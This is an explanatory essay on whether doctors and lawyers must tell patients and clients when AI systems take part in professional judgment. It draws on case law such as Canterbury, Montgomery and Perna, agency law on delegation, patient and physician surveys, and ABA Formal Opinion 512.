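# Informed consent when professionals delegate judgment to AI systems

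## Informed consent and delegation: the background

Informed consent is agreement that a competent person gives voluntarily, knowing and understanding what matters to the decision. Doctors need it before they operate, and lawyers need it before they act for a client despite a conflict of interest. In recent years doctors and lawyers have begun to delegate parts of their work to AI systems, including parts that call for judgment, often without the patient's or client's knowledge.

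*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez 2026) begins with an imagined case. A doctor whom the patient has grown to trust explains that an MRI scan shows no tumour, and signs the report. Weeks later the patient learns that an algorithm, which the doctor never mentioned, had ruled out cancer. Radiology accounts for most of the AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared, and such systems already sort radiologists' queues of scans and flag suspected abnormalities.

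The patient in this story agreed to the scan but never had a chance to consider that something other than the doctor would do the judging. Lawyers use "principal" for the person on whose behalf a professional acts, and here the term covers both patients and clients. A professional delegates judgment by letting another person or a system settle a question that the principal engaged the professional to settle. Using an instrument is different because the professional still makes the judgment, as when a radiologist enlarges an image and then decides what it shows.

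### The three conditions of consent

Consent requires disclosure, understanding and voluntariness. The professional must tell the principal the relevant facts, and the principal must understand them and then choose freely. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., described true consent as "the informed exercise of a choice" and added that it must be free from imposition on the patient.

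Judges have distinguished between telling a patient something and the patient understanding it. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor does not fulfil the duty to inform by "bombarding the patient with technical information" that she is unlikely to understand, and that having her sign a consent form as a matter of routine is even less adequate. On voluntariness, the court quoted the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors: a doctor may recommend an option but must not press the patient to accept it.

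The conditions can fail separately. A hospital that mentions AI deep in an admission form has disclosed it, but few patients will have understood what it means for them. Another patient may understand that software reads the scans but have little choice, because the only hospital within reach offers no other reading. A doctor can also tell a patient about the software (disclosure, or notification) without asking whether the patient agrees to it. In the MRI case, the doctor did not tell the patient about the software at all.

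### Two standards for what a doctor must disclose

Courts have used two standards to decide what a doctor must tell a patient. The reasonable-doctor standard requires the information that other competent doctors would disclose, while the reasonable-patient standard requires what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know.

Jerry Canterbury was a nineteen-year-old FBI clerk-typist when he consulted the neurosurgeon William Spence about pain between his shoulder blades. Spence recommended a laminectomy, the removal of the rear arch of a vertebra, but did not mention a risk of paralysis, which he later put at about 1%. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he had lost the use of his legs. Spence testified that telling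 patients about the risk was not good medical practice because it might deter them from surgery they needed.

The D.C. Circuit declined to ask whether doctors customarily disclosed such a risk, as most American courts that had dealt with the problem would have done. Its judges doubted that any real custom existed and suspected that doctors testifying about one might just be giving their own opinions. More fundamentally, they thought a duty that depended on medical custom would let doctors make a decision that belonged to patients. They chose a test of materiality instead, under which a risk is material if a reasonable person in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position would probably give it weight in deciding on the treatment.

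The duty to disclose has limits. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without first discussing the risks, and may withhold information that would itself harm the patient, but not merely because the patient might refuse treatment. A patient who sues over an undisclosed risk must also prove that the risk came about and that a prudent person would have declined the treatment if told of it.

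In the United Kingdom, the reasonable-doctor standard lasted, at least formally, until 2015. It rested on the Bolam test, under which doctors are not negligent if they act as a responsible body of medical opinion would. That year the UK Supreme Court decided the case of Mrs Montgomery, who has diabetes and had faced a risk of about 9 to 10% of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during delivery. Her doctor had a policy of not mentioning this risk, because women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean section. The court held that the doctor should have disclosed it. The judges reasoned that if professional practice set the standard, courts might end up approving differences in practice that came only from how much respect each doctor thought patients deserved.

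The judges' own test goes a little further than the American one. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably care about it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The threshold is not a fixed percentage, because a risk's significance also depends on the nature of the harm and on the alternatives. The judges considered objections, including that some patients would rather trust their doctors than hear every risk, and that consultations are too short for such discussions. They replied that a patient may decline to hear the risks, and that hurried doctors are the ones who need a legal obligation to pause.

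American states still differ on which of these standards to apply, and the choice matters a good deal for AI. Under the professional custom standard, a doctor who doesn't tell patients about software is fairly safe from liability as long as colleagues don't tell them either, and with a new technology, silence is likely to be the custom at first. Evidence of what patients want to know becomes relevant under the reasonable patient standard. In both cases, however, the judges were concerned with the risks of a treatment and the alternatives to it. Who or what read the scan is not obviously either of these, so Rodriguez has to draw an analogy with decisions about substituted surgeons and trainees.

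### The lawyers' definition

The American Bar Association (ABA) defines informed consent in Rule 1.0(e) of its Model Rules, which serve as a template for the states' own rules of conduct for lawyers. *Informed Consent in the Practice of Law*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that the ABA adopted the term in 2002 and that it came from medicine. Under the definition, which appears under a different letter in Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.0*, a person gives informed consent by agreeing to a "proposed course of conduct" after the lawyer has adequately explained its material risks and the reasonably available alternatives. A comment to the rule, which the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes prints with that state's version, adds that a lawyer must ordinarily explain the facts that give rise to the situation, the advantages and disadvantages of the proposal, and the client's other options.

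A "course of conduct" is broader than a medical treatment and could easily include giving a client's documents to an AI system. But the definition of consent doesn't settle when a lawyer has to obtain it. According to *Informed Consent in the Practice of Law*, it is unclear how far the doctrine applies outside confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Clients clearly set the objectives of the representation and decide whether to accept a settlement and, in criminal cases, how to plead, whether to waive a jury and whether to testify. The choice of research or drafting software looks more like a question of means, which lawyers have tended to regard as theirs to decide. The ABA addressed this choice for generative AI in Formal Opinion 512.

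### When an agent may delegate

Agency law bears more directly on delegation. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an authoritative summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the agent, agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and subject to the principal's control. A lawyer is an agent in this sense, but a doctor usually is not, because she treats the patient and does not act in the patient's name. In medicine, the rules of agency are therefore only an analogy.

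An agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, roughly "a delegate cannot delegate". Kolt writes that an agent typically may delegate only when the principal has given it reason to believe he consents, or when an emergency prevents the agent from asking and the principal's interests need protection.

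A 1921 decision by the Supreme Court of Oklahoma illustrates the rule. The L. B. Grant Lumber Company had an agent, Al Rucker, to inspect and accept lumber. Without the company's knowledge, Rucker's employee R. E. Reese did one inspection in his place and accepted the goods. The company later refused to pay $538 of a $666.18 bill, complaining of shortages and worthless boards. A jury found for the seller, but the court reversed. It held that Rucker could have used assistants for "purely ministerial and unimportant details", but that inspecting lumber took experience and judgment. The company had presumably chosen Rucker because it trusted his judgment, so Reese's acceptance did not bind it.

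The fault lay in the unauthorised substitution, so the judges did not need to find that Reese had inspected badly. The substitution would have been a fault even if Reese had been the better inspector. Similarly, an AI system's accuracy is a good reason for a principal to agree to its use, but it does not prove that the principal has agreed.

California's *Civil Code section 2349* codifies the rule. Unless the principal forbids it, an agent may delegate an act that is purely mechanical, that only the subagent can lawfully perform, that local usage allows agents to delegate, or that the principal has specially authorised the agent to delegate. If enough professionals delegate to AI systems without asking, local usage could in time authorise the practice, much as a custom of silence protects doctors under the reasonable-doctor standard. An agent who delegates remains responsible, however. Under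 California's *Probate Code Section 4205* (2022), for example, a person who holds a power of attorney is responsible to the principal for any mechanical acts they delegate.

The American Law Institute is stricter when an agent wants permission for conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as using the principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes. The agent must disclose all material facts, and the principal must agree to a specific act or to acts of a specified type. A general clause authorising "technology" would probably not meet that requirement.

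None of these rules applies to software directly. Only a person, an organisation or a government can be an agent, and, as Powell notes, the Restatement classes computer programs as instrumentalities of whoever uses them. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, accept this and use agency law to specify harms to avoid. Under current law, then, a doctor who runs a scan through an algorithm is probably no more delegating than one who looks at it through a magnifying glass. But the reason for the rule is that the principal relied on a particular person's judgment, and that reason applies equally when a program settles the question in that person's place. Whether a program does so depends on how much the professional still has to decide.

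### Five steps of AI involvement

The scale below orders uses of AI by how much they leave to the professional.

| Step | What the AI system does | Medical example | Legal example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looking up | Finds or summarises existing information, from which the professional draws conclusions | A doctor requests a summary of current treatment guidelines | A lawyer searches for cases on a filing deadline |
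| Drafting | Produces text for the professional to correct and adopt | An ambient scribe, software that records a consultation, drafts the clinical note | A system drafts a contract clause |
| Recommending | Proposes an answer, which the professional weighs against other evidence | Software suggests a diagnosis from the history, laboratory results and images | A system rates a claim as weak and suggests settling |
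| Deciding subject to review | Gives an answer that stands unless a person changes it | An algorithm reads a scan as clear and a doctor signs the report | A system marks documents as privileged and a lawyer checks a sample |
| Acting alone | Completes the task with nobody checking the individual case | A system renews a routine prescription | An AI agent, which carries out tasks over several steps, files a standard form |

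Looking up information and most drafting are close to the ministerial tasks that agents have always been free to delegate. A system that decides subject to review, or acts alone, has taken over the judgment. Recommending is harder to classify. A doctor who forms her own view and then compares it with the software's has delegated nothing, while a doctor who has never departed from the software's recommendations may have delegated a great deal. Kolt makes a simpler distinction between "copilots", language models that produce content on request, and "autopilots", AI agents that take actions towards a goal. That distinction is useful for the top of the scale, but it overlooks the middle, where a model that only produces text can still determine a diagnosis.

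The stakes of a use are separate from how independently the system acts. A program that books appointments acts alone, but its mistakes do little harm, whereas a wrong dose in a summary that a doctor only consults could kill someone. Some uses are hard to classify. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's comparison of surveys on medical AI, gives the example of a model that decides which scans radiologists read first. The model diagnoses nobody, but if no one checks the order, it acts alone in deciding who waits. The MRI case is formally one of deciding subject to review, but if the doctor only signed, it was closer to acting alone.

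### How many patients know

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 16% thought a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care, 37% thought not, and 46% were not sure (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). A few months earlier, the American Medical Association had reported in a press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), that 81% of physicians were using AI in their practices.

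The two figures are not directly comparable because the two organisations measured different things. The Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked respondents whether, to the best of their knowledge, any provider had ever used AI "as part of your healthcare". It gave no list of uses, so respondents decided for themselves what counted. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gave physicians 17 use cases and asked which of them they currently incorporated into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% named at least one. The association added a further 9% who were uncertain which uses their practice offered, for a total of 81% that the full report labels "any awareness or use". The stricter figure of 72% is a little under double the 2023 figure of 38%.

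Patients also don't see many of the uses that physicians named. The most common was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%. About 30% used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 19% used it to draft replies to patients' messages. Only 17% reported using it to assist with diagnosis. The physicians' survey counts a doctor who looks up a guideline with an AI tool as a user, but her patient could reasonably answer "no" to Pew even if he had watched her do it.

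Other differences would, if anything, widen the gap. Pew asked about any provider at any time, and most adults have seen several, so a patient should be more likely to have encountered AI than the share of doctors using it this year suggests. Hospitals also run systems that no individual doctor chose. Ashoo cites federal data showing that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024. These figures can't be used to calculate how many patients have had AI used in their care without knowing it, but the number is probably large. The 46% who told Pew they were not sure are better evidence of the problem than any subtraction of one survey figure from another. Even among those who said a provider had used AI, 32% understood not too well or not at all well how it was used.

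Yam and colleagues found that 72% of patients consider it extremely or very important to be told about the use of AI. Asked about particular tasks, 81% wanted to know about AI that makes a diagnosis or analyses scans, 72% about AI that takes notes, 64% about prescription refills and 56% about scheduling. Patients' wish to be told seems to depend more on the stakes than on how independently the system works, although Pew's questions did not specify how much a human would check. When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it, clear liability rules came first, and requirements for patient consent and disclosure came last. That ranking measures what would encourage doctors to use AI, not what they think they owe their patients.

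## Is AI involvement a fact the patient must be told?

The use of AI is not obviously a risk of a treatment or an alternative to it, so the case for disclosure relies on a small group of legal decisions in which patients knew what would be done to them but not who would do it.

### Surgeons, trainees and outside readers

In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), Dr Pirozzi, a urologist, recommended that Mr Perna have an operation to remove kidney stones. Pirozzi's group practice treated patients as a team and decided just before each operation who would perform it. The group did not tell patients this, although anyone who asked for a particular surgeon would get him. Perna said he had asked for Pirozzi, and Pirozzi's name was on the consent form. On the day of the operation Pirozzi was off duty, and two colleagues who did not know whose name was on the form operated instead. Perna had complications and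 sued.

The New Jersey Supreme Court held that a patient may choose a surgeon and "refuse to accept a substitute". It compared an operation by the wrong surgeon to an operation on the wrong part of the body. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the Harvard law professor Cohen considers whether such decisions could apply to AI. He points out that the court classed the claim against the two operating surgeons as battery, an unauthorised touching, and the claim against Pirozzi, the surgeon the patient had chosen, as a breach of his duty of care. The court did not rely on informed consent, but Cohen thinks a court today might well do so on the same facts.

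A similar question arises with trainees. The judges in *Perna* accepted that a patient may agree to let a resident, a doctor still in specialist training, operate under supervision, but said that the consent form should reflect that decision. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), Oklahoma's Supreme Court held that a surgeon needs the patient's consent before letting a non-doctor perform significant portions of an operation and so exposing the patient to a heightened risk of injury. In *Grabowski v. Quigley* (1996), a Pennsylvania appeals court let a patient sue even though the chosen surgeon did part of the back operation. That surgeon was unavailable at the start, so a colleague began and the chosen surgeon took over midway.

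In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, Rodriguez also cites decisions about outsourced diagnostic readings. These are the closest to radiology software, because only the interpretation is delegated. Rodriguez infers from all these cases that courts regard the identity and role of the decision-maker as important to a patient's choice. AI systems now share that role, since they can anchor a radiologist's first impression of a scan. Rodriguez concludes that such nonhuman judgment is itself a material fact under the reasonable-patient standard of *Canterbury*.

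The step from the cases to the principle is the most doubtful part of this argument. The court in *Hurley* tied its rule to a heightened risk of injury, and an algorithm may well lower the risk. *Perna* supports the principle better, since the judges did not ask whether the substitutes were worse surgeons. But Perna said he had asked for Pirozzi by name, and the court was partly enforcing an agreement. Few patients ask for a radiologist who works without software, and many never learn the radiologist's name. A court that followed *Perna* closely could say that the hospital had promised only a competent reading and had provided one.

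### The Algorithmic Disclosure Rule

Rodriguez proposes that doctors should have to tell patients about AI once it becomes a "meaningful participant" in a judgment about diagnosis or treatment, rather than a background tool. Patients would learn who or what exercised authority over their care. Doctors would not have to explain how the software works, and patients would not gain a right to veto its use or to be assessed by humans alone.

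On the five-step scale, looking up guidelines and drafting notes would normally fall below this trigger, and a system whose answer stands unless someone changes it would fall above it. Systems that make recommendations could fall on either side, and it is hard to say which. A radiologist who forms an opinion before opening the software's output could fairly call it a background tool. If she sees the flagged area first, it may shape what she looks for without her noticing, so she can't easily judge how much the software contributed to her opinion. It would make more sense for a hospital to decide in advance whether each system meets the trigger. Some of the routes Rodriguez suggests for introducing the rule, such as hospital governance and regulatory labelling, would allow that.

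The rule also gives patients less than the precedents did. Perna was entitled to refuse the other surgeons, whereas a patient under the Algorithmic Disclosure Rule is entitled only to be told about the algorithm, and can then accept the result, seek a second opinion or go elsewhere. This makes the rule much easier for hospitals to follow. It also somewhat weakens the analogy between the algorithm and a substitute surgeon, because if the two were truly alike, the patient should be able to refuse the algorithm.

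### Substitute surgeon or textbook?

Cohen compares AI to the ordinary sources a doctor may draw on when choosing a treatment, such as half-remembered lectures, recent journal articles and how her last thirty patients fared. Nobody thinks she must list these for the patient. Automatic electrocardiogram (ECG) readers, which interpret the trace of a patient's heartbeat, are even closer to AI. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) notes that doctors do not usually discuss them with patients, even though they affect treatment. Consent to a treatment can also cover the tools it involves. In *Sinclair v. Block* (1993), a Pennsylvania court decided that a doctor needed no special consent to use forceps during a delivery.

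An algorithm gives an answer about a particular patient, whereas a textbook makes only general statements that the doctor must apply. But an ECG reader also gives an answer about a particular patient, so a better test is whether the doctor can check the answer and does so. A cardiologist can read the trace herself, and the automatic interpretation saves her time or catches a mistake. A family doctor usually cannot diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from a photograph. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the marketing of IDx-DR, a system for primary care that either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in twelve months, without any clinician interpreting the image. It does part of an eye specialist's job. By this test, the same program could be used like a textbook in one clinic and as a substitute for a specialist in another,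 which is awkward for any rule based on a list of products.

Cohen likewise thinks the comparison with a substitute becomes stronger the more automatically the doctor adopts the software's recommendation. He thinks a patient who went to a renowned diagnostician and unknowingly received a junior colleague's diagnosis might have a claim. But he is not sure how far this helps. Patients arguably have a stronger expectation that their chosen doctor will personally operate than that she will personally work out a recommendation. Courts have seldom applied informed consent to diagnosis, and some states require it only for surgery and other invasive procedures.

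The opacity of many AI systems matters less to disclosure when doctors have good reason to trust them. Cohen argues that a doctor who recommends aspirin does not tell the patient that she has no idea how it works. She has good reason to believe that it does work, and she may have equally good reason to trust an algorithm whose reasoning nobody can explain. She would have no such reason to trust a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy, and a patient would certainly want to know if she had consulted one. A reasonable patient has a much better case for wanting to know about an algorithm that no regulator has reviewed and nobody has tested properly.

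In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared AI to a plumber's tools, which he would not ask about, while another wanted to know if AI had influenced his physician's opinion.

### What American law requires

Cohen concluded that American doctors are generally not liable for failing to tell patients that AI helped form a recommendation. Under the reasonable-doctor standard, there was not yet an established practice of disclosing it. The nearest equivalent was older computerised decision aids, and his impression was that few doctors mentioned those. Under the reasonable-patient standard, he expected courts to treat the software as one more input to the doctor's reasoning.

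Cohen thought a claim was more plausible if a doctor misled a patient who had asked about AI, if the software was effectively in charge, or if the doctor had no good grounds to believe it worked. He also considered hospitals that adopt a system to save money at the patient's expense, drawing on *Moore v. Regents* (1990), in which a doctor removed a patient's spleen without revealing that he intended to develop a cell line from it. California's Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose research or economic interests that may affect their judgment. Even in these situations, Cohen did not expect patients to win easily.

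Hatherley (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Data over dialogue*, considered Cohen too sceptical and added two situations in which the law might require disclosure. The doctor might have a financial stake in the system's developer or little experience of using the system. The first follows fairly directly from *Moore*, but the duty would concern the financial stake and would apply equally to a doctor who had invested in a maker of any other medical equipment. For the second, Hatherley relied on *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that a surgeon's inexperience was material to a patient who became quadriplegic after brain surgery. Most American courts have rejected that approach because they regard only information about the procedure as material.

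Later commentary mostly agrees with Cohen about the general rule. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke says there is little case law and that current doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases. She favours "proportionate transparency", under which the doctor's duty to explain grows with the AI's influence on treatment. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, legal analyses from the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany suggest that existing concepts such as material risk and reasonable alternatives can accommodate AI. Legislatures can also impose a duty directly, as Italy did in a 2025 law cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*.

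Rodriguez, Cohen and Gerke largely agree that disclosure matters most when the software largely determines the decision. Rodriguez believes that *Canterbury*, properly understood, already supports a duty to disclose in those cases, while Cohen doubts that courts would accept one.

### Why a lawsuit would usually fail

Even if a court accepted that the doctor should have mentioned the AI, the patient would still have to show that an undisclosed risk came about and that a prudent person would have chosen differently if told. The hypothetical case that opens Cohen's article shows how demanding this is. A man has prostate cancer, and his doctor recommends removing the prostate rather than monitoring the tumour (active surveillance). She explains that surgery may cause incontinence and erectile dysfunction, but does not mention that she based her recommendation on an AI system's analysis of his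 age, the size of the tumour and other details in his medical record. Suppose he has the operation, becomes permanently incontinent and then finds out about the AI.

There was no emergency, and in a state with a reasonable-patient standard he might persuade a court that the AI's role was material, particularly if the doctor had simply adopted its answer. He would then have to show that an undisclosed risk came about, but the doctor did warn him about incontinence. She did not mention the risk that the software would recommend surgery to a man who would have been better off without it, and his incontinence does not prove that this happened. If the experts agree that surgery was the better choice for a tumour like his, he will probably lose on this point.

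Causation is even harder to prove. The patient will say that he would have chosen surveillance, but a court that follows *Canterbury* asks what a prudent person would have done, because hindsight biases an injured patient's testimony. If the doctor had mentioned the AI, she would have told him that she and the software both recommended surgery. The operation, its risks and the alternative would have been the same. Some men would have asked for a second opinion, but others would have found the agreement reassuring, so it is difficult to show that a prudent person would have refused surgery.

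His position would be stronger if the developer had warned that the system recommended surgery too often for small tumours like his, and the doctor knew about the warning. A prudent man might well have declined the operation on hearing that, and if this patient's surgery was unnecessary, the undisclosed risk came about. But he would probably also have an ordinary malpractice claim against the doctor for following advice she knew to be unreliable, so he would have little need of informed consent law.

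The patient in the MRI story would face a different difficulty because there was no treatment to decline. If the algorithm had missed a tumour, the patient would have to prove that they would have sought another reading if told about the AI, and that this reading would have found the tumour early enough to make a difference.

A battery claim would avoid most of these problems. The court in *Grabowski* noted that a patient who proves an unauthorised invasion of the body can recover at least nominal damages, even if the invasion did no harm. But software that reads a scan or recommends a treatment touches nobody, so such a claim would probably fail. Lawsuits could still affect what doctors say. Cohen observes that even a remote threat of liability has often prompted the medical profession to issue practice guidelines.

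### Is there a moral duty to tell?

A doctor may have a moral duty to disclose information even when the law does not require it. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) argues that doctors have no moral duty to disclose their use of AI, reversing the position he took in his thesis. He limits this claim to systems that support a doctor's decisions and do not continue to learn after release. He argues only that staying silent is not wrong, and leaves open whether disclosure would be better. He rejects four arguments for a duty to disclose, based on risk, rights, materiality and autonomy.

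Supporters of the risk argument point out that attackers could feed a system manipulated images, that a system may perform worse in a new hospital than it did in development, and that it may be less accurate for some ethnic groups. Hatherley thinks the danger from attacks is exaggerated, since their main use would be insurance fraud and simple detectors catch them. He argues that hospitals should improve unreliable systems, restrict them to a minor role or not use them, because asking patients to accept the danger puts the responsibility on the wrong people. He adds that nobody expects doctors to disclose their own biases.

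He seems right about attacks, but his answer on reliability overlooks systems that are worth using despite some risk. In *Canterbury*, the risk of paralysis was a reason to tell the patient, not necessarily a reason to stop performing the operation. Cohen imagines a breast cancer system that is less accurate for African-American women because too few were included in its training data, but still better for them than the alternative. He suggests that doctors might disclose this, much as they would when offering a dying patient a drug that has worked only on a different cancer. Bridges (2024), in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues more firmly that obstetricians and other providers should disclose their reliance on AI that probably encodes racial bias. The comparison with doctors' own biases is harder to answer, but patients at least know that their doctor is human, and they cannot make allowances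 for an AI system if they don't know it is being used.

The argument from rights depends on a proposal by Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm that patients may refuse any use of AI in their diagnosis or treatment planning. They base this on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, for example that AI might monopolise diagnosis. A patient who does not know about the AI cannot refuse it. Hatherley replies that such a right would be far too broad. People have long had rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers try to control the cost of treatment, but those concerns do not entitle patients to opt out. If patients could refuse AI, hospitals might also have to keep AI-free versions of basic equipment such as MRI machines.

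This objection succeeds against a general right to refuse. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* similarly describes patients' claims over a doctor's internal reasoning tools as less clearly established than those over their bodies and health information. A refusal is easier to defend if the patient objects to, for example, sending records to an outside company. But patients can have a right to know without having a right to refuse. Rodriguez's rule gives patients no veto, so the objection does not apply to it.

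Jessica Findley and colleagues argue that the use of AI is material because many patients would change their decisions if they knew about it. As evidence, they cite algorithmic aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's answers even when they are better than a human's. Hatherley objects that researchers have observed aversion to algorithms but not to doctors who use them. He also argues that a reasonable patient would not act on an irrational bias.

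Both sides of this dispute set a higher bar for disclosure than the law does. Under *Canterbury*, a risk is material if a reasonable patient would probably give it weight. Whether the patient would have decided differently is a question of causation. *Disclosure of AI Use in Radiology*, a single-centre survey by Briody, Singh and colleagues, found that 96% of respondents wanted to be told if AI interpreted their imaging. That is some evidence that patients give the fact weight, although it does not show that they would refuse the scan. Hatherley's strongest objection is that patients' preferences cannot settle the matter on their own. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but the doctor would not owe them that information. Supporters of disclosure therefore need to show that patients have a legitimate interest in knowing about AI involvement. The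 substitution cases help because courts in those cases recognised a legitimate interest in who does the work.

Supporters of the autonomy argument worry about the values built into software. IBM's Watson for Oncology favoured the cancer treatments most likely to prolong life, although some patients care more about quality of life. In his thesis, Hatherley thought that doctors had to disclose such systems and the values in them. A year later, he argued that textbooks contain values too, and that software poses little threat to autonomy as long as the doctor knows what it favours and discusses the options properly. He is probably right that a cancer patient mainly needs to hear that one treatment offers a longer life and another a more comfortable one, which a doctor should explain with or without software. But his condition demands a lot of doctors. A doctor who does not know what the developers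 chose to maximise cannot correct for it, and her patient may never learn that there was a choice.

Honesty is another reason for disclosure, apart from these four. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* argues that a truthful doctor should mention AI use that matters to a particular patient, even if most people would not consider it material. But patients may not ask about AI if it has never occurred to them that their doctor might use it, and the doctor may not realise that they would care. A duty only to answer questions truthfully therefore mainly protects patients who know enough to ask.

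### Disclosure as a way to avoid blame

Hatherley also warns that a duty to disclose could harm patients. If a hospital tells patients that it uses a poorly tested system, the hospital, its doctors and the developer may all use that disclosure to avoid accountability for the harm that follows. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) raise a related concern in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, where they urge bioethicists to separate respect for patients' autonomy from beneficence and justice, the duties to benefit patients and to treat them fairly. Telling a patient about a biased system may respect her autonomy, but it does not make the system less biased.

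Disclosure may help a hospital avoid blame, but that is a reason to limit what disclosure can excuse, not to withhold it. A surgeon who has warned a patient about paralysis is still liable for operating carelessly, and courts could treat warnings about AI in the same way. Silence can also help a hospital avoid blame, because a patient who never learns that an algorithm read her scan is unlikely to ask whether anyone had tested it.

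## When lawyers and other advisers must tell clients, and when they must ask

Very little of the law on what doctors must tell patients mentions AI, but American lawyers have had a national ethics opinion on it since July 2024, when the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512. The opinion applies the Model Rules to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or other content on request. Mondaq's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* notes that the association's opinions are persuasive but not binding. State bars and courts can therefore take a different view, and some have.

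### Opinion 512 as a decision procedure

The committee organized its opinion by professional duty, such as competence, confidentiality and fees. A lawyer deciding whether to speak to a client can turn the opinion into four questions.

1. Would the AI system be giving advice, negotiating or doing other work that needs a lawyer's judgment, with no lawyer involved? If so, the lawyer may not use it that way.
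2. Will information about the client's matter go into a tool that learns from what its users enter? If so, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent first.
3. Will the output influence a significant decision, does using the tool affect the fee, or has the client asked about AI? If so, the lawyer must discuss it with the client.
4. If the answer to all of these is no, the lawyer may usually say nothing, although the committee thinks that telling clients anyway can be good communication.

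An adviser can have to both discuss a single use of AI with the client and get the client's consent to it, because the duty to tell comes mainly from the rule on communication and the duty to ask comes from the rule on confidentiality.

### When the lawyer must ask

The committee is worried about tools that may draw on one user's input when they answer another user. The risk exists even if only one firm uses the tool. A lawyer could enter facts from a client's case, and a colleague could later receive some of them in an answer and pass them to a different client or put them in a court filing. The duty of confidentiality covers all information relating to the representation, whatever its source, so the lawyer cannot avoid the problem by entering only facts that seem harmless.

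To obtain informed consent, the lawyer must explain:

- why, in the lawyer's best judgment, the tool is worth using
- what kinds of client information will go into it
- how great the risk is, including the risk that later users will gain access to the information
- how other people could use the information against the client
- how the tool will benefit the client's case.

A general clause in an engagement letter is not enough for consent under Opinion 512. Three months before the opinion, a task force of the New York State Bar Association had suggested such a clause. *New York Bar Association New AI Guidance Part 2* (Legal Tech Monitor, 2024) reported that the letter would tell clients that the firm "may use generative AI tools", and the client would acknowledge receiving it. According to *New York State Bar Association Warns That AI Must Not Compromise Attorney-Client Privilege* (Alexander,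 2024), the task force wanted clients to know when lawyers used AI in their cases. The clause does roughly that, but it does not identify a tool, the information the tool will receive or what could go wrong.

Firms can still use standard wording for disclosure. The IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, publishes a sample notice that firms may adapt for engagement materials or their websites. It agrees with the ABA that any consent a lawyer needs must be informed. A firm could therefore give every client the notice and talk separately with those whose information it wants to enter into a risky tool.

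The committee did not define very carefully when lawyers need client consent. In discussing confidentiality, it requires consent for self-learning tools and says that the risk depends on the client, the matter, the task and the tool. In discussing communication, it describes the duty as if it covered entering client information into any generative AI tool. A lawyer would then need consent even to summarise a deposition with a tool that does not store the information or learn from it. The narrower version fits the committee's reasons better, because they concern information leaking from one user to another. But it makes the duty depend on the vendor's terms of use and privacy policy, which the committee expects lawyers to read and understand, or to have an expert explain. Lawyers do not need consent if they use the tool only to generate ideas and enter nothing about the client's matter.

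### When the lawyer must tell

Model Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to consult clients about the means they use and to explain enough for clients to make informed decisions. The ABA committee concludes that lawyers must consult the client when an AI tool's output will influence a significant decision, such as when a lawyer relies on AI to evaluate the likely outcome of a case or to help select a jury. The committee reasons that a client would want to know whether the lawyer is exercising independent judgment or deferring to the tool. Rodriguez's Algorithmic Disclosure Rule has a similar trigger, but Rodriguez was arguing for a new rule, while the committee was interpreting an existing one.

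Lawyers must also answer truthfully if a client asks whether they used AI, and must follow any disclosure terms in the engagement agreement or in the guidelines that large companies issue to their outside lawyers. A client who hired a lawyer for her particular skill may reasonably expect her to do the work herself, and using AI without the client's knowledge could violate that expectation. For other cases, the committee lists considerations such as how important the tool is to the task, how important the task is to the case, and whether knowing about the tool would affect the client's confidence in the work.

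Fees are a separate reason to tell clients about the use of AI. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the time she spends entering information into an AI program, even if it's only fifteen minutes, and for the time she spends checking the draft, but not for the hours the program saved. A lawyer who charges a flat fee may be unreasonable to keep it the same when the program does most of the work in minutes. In either case, the client can't judge whether the fee is reasonable without knowing that the lawyer used AI.

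For guidance on what counts as significant, the committee looks to earlier bar opinions on temporary lawyers, whom firms hire for a single project or a busy period. Those opinions required firms to tell clients about temporary lawyers whose involvement was significant or otherwise material. In 2004, California's bar asked whether bringing in an outside lawyer was a significant development in the case. In a 2010 opinion on outsourcing, Virginia's bar saw little purpose in telling clients about clerical support or even basic legal research if no confidential information left the firm.

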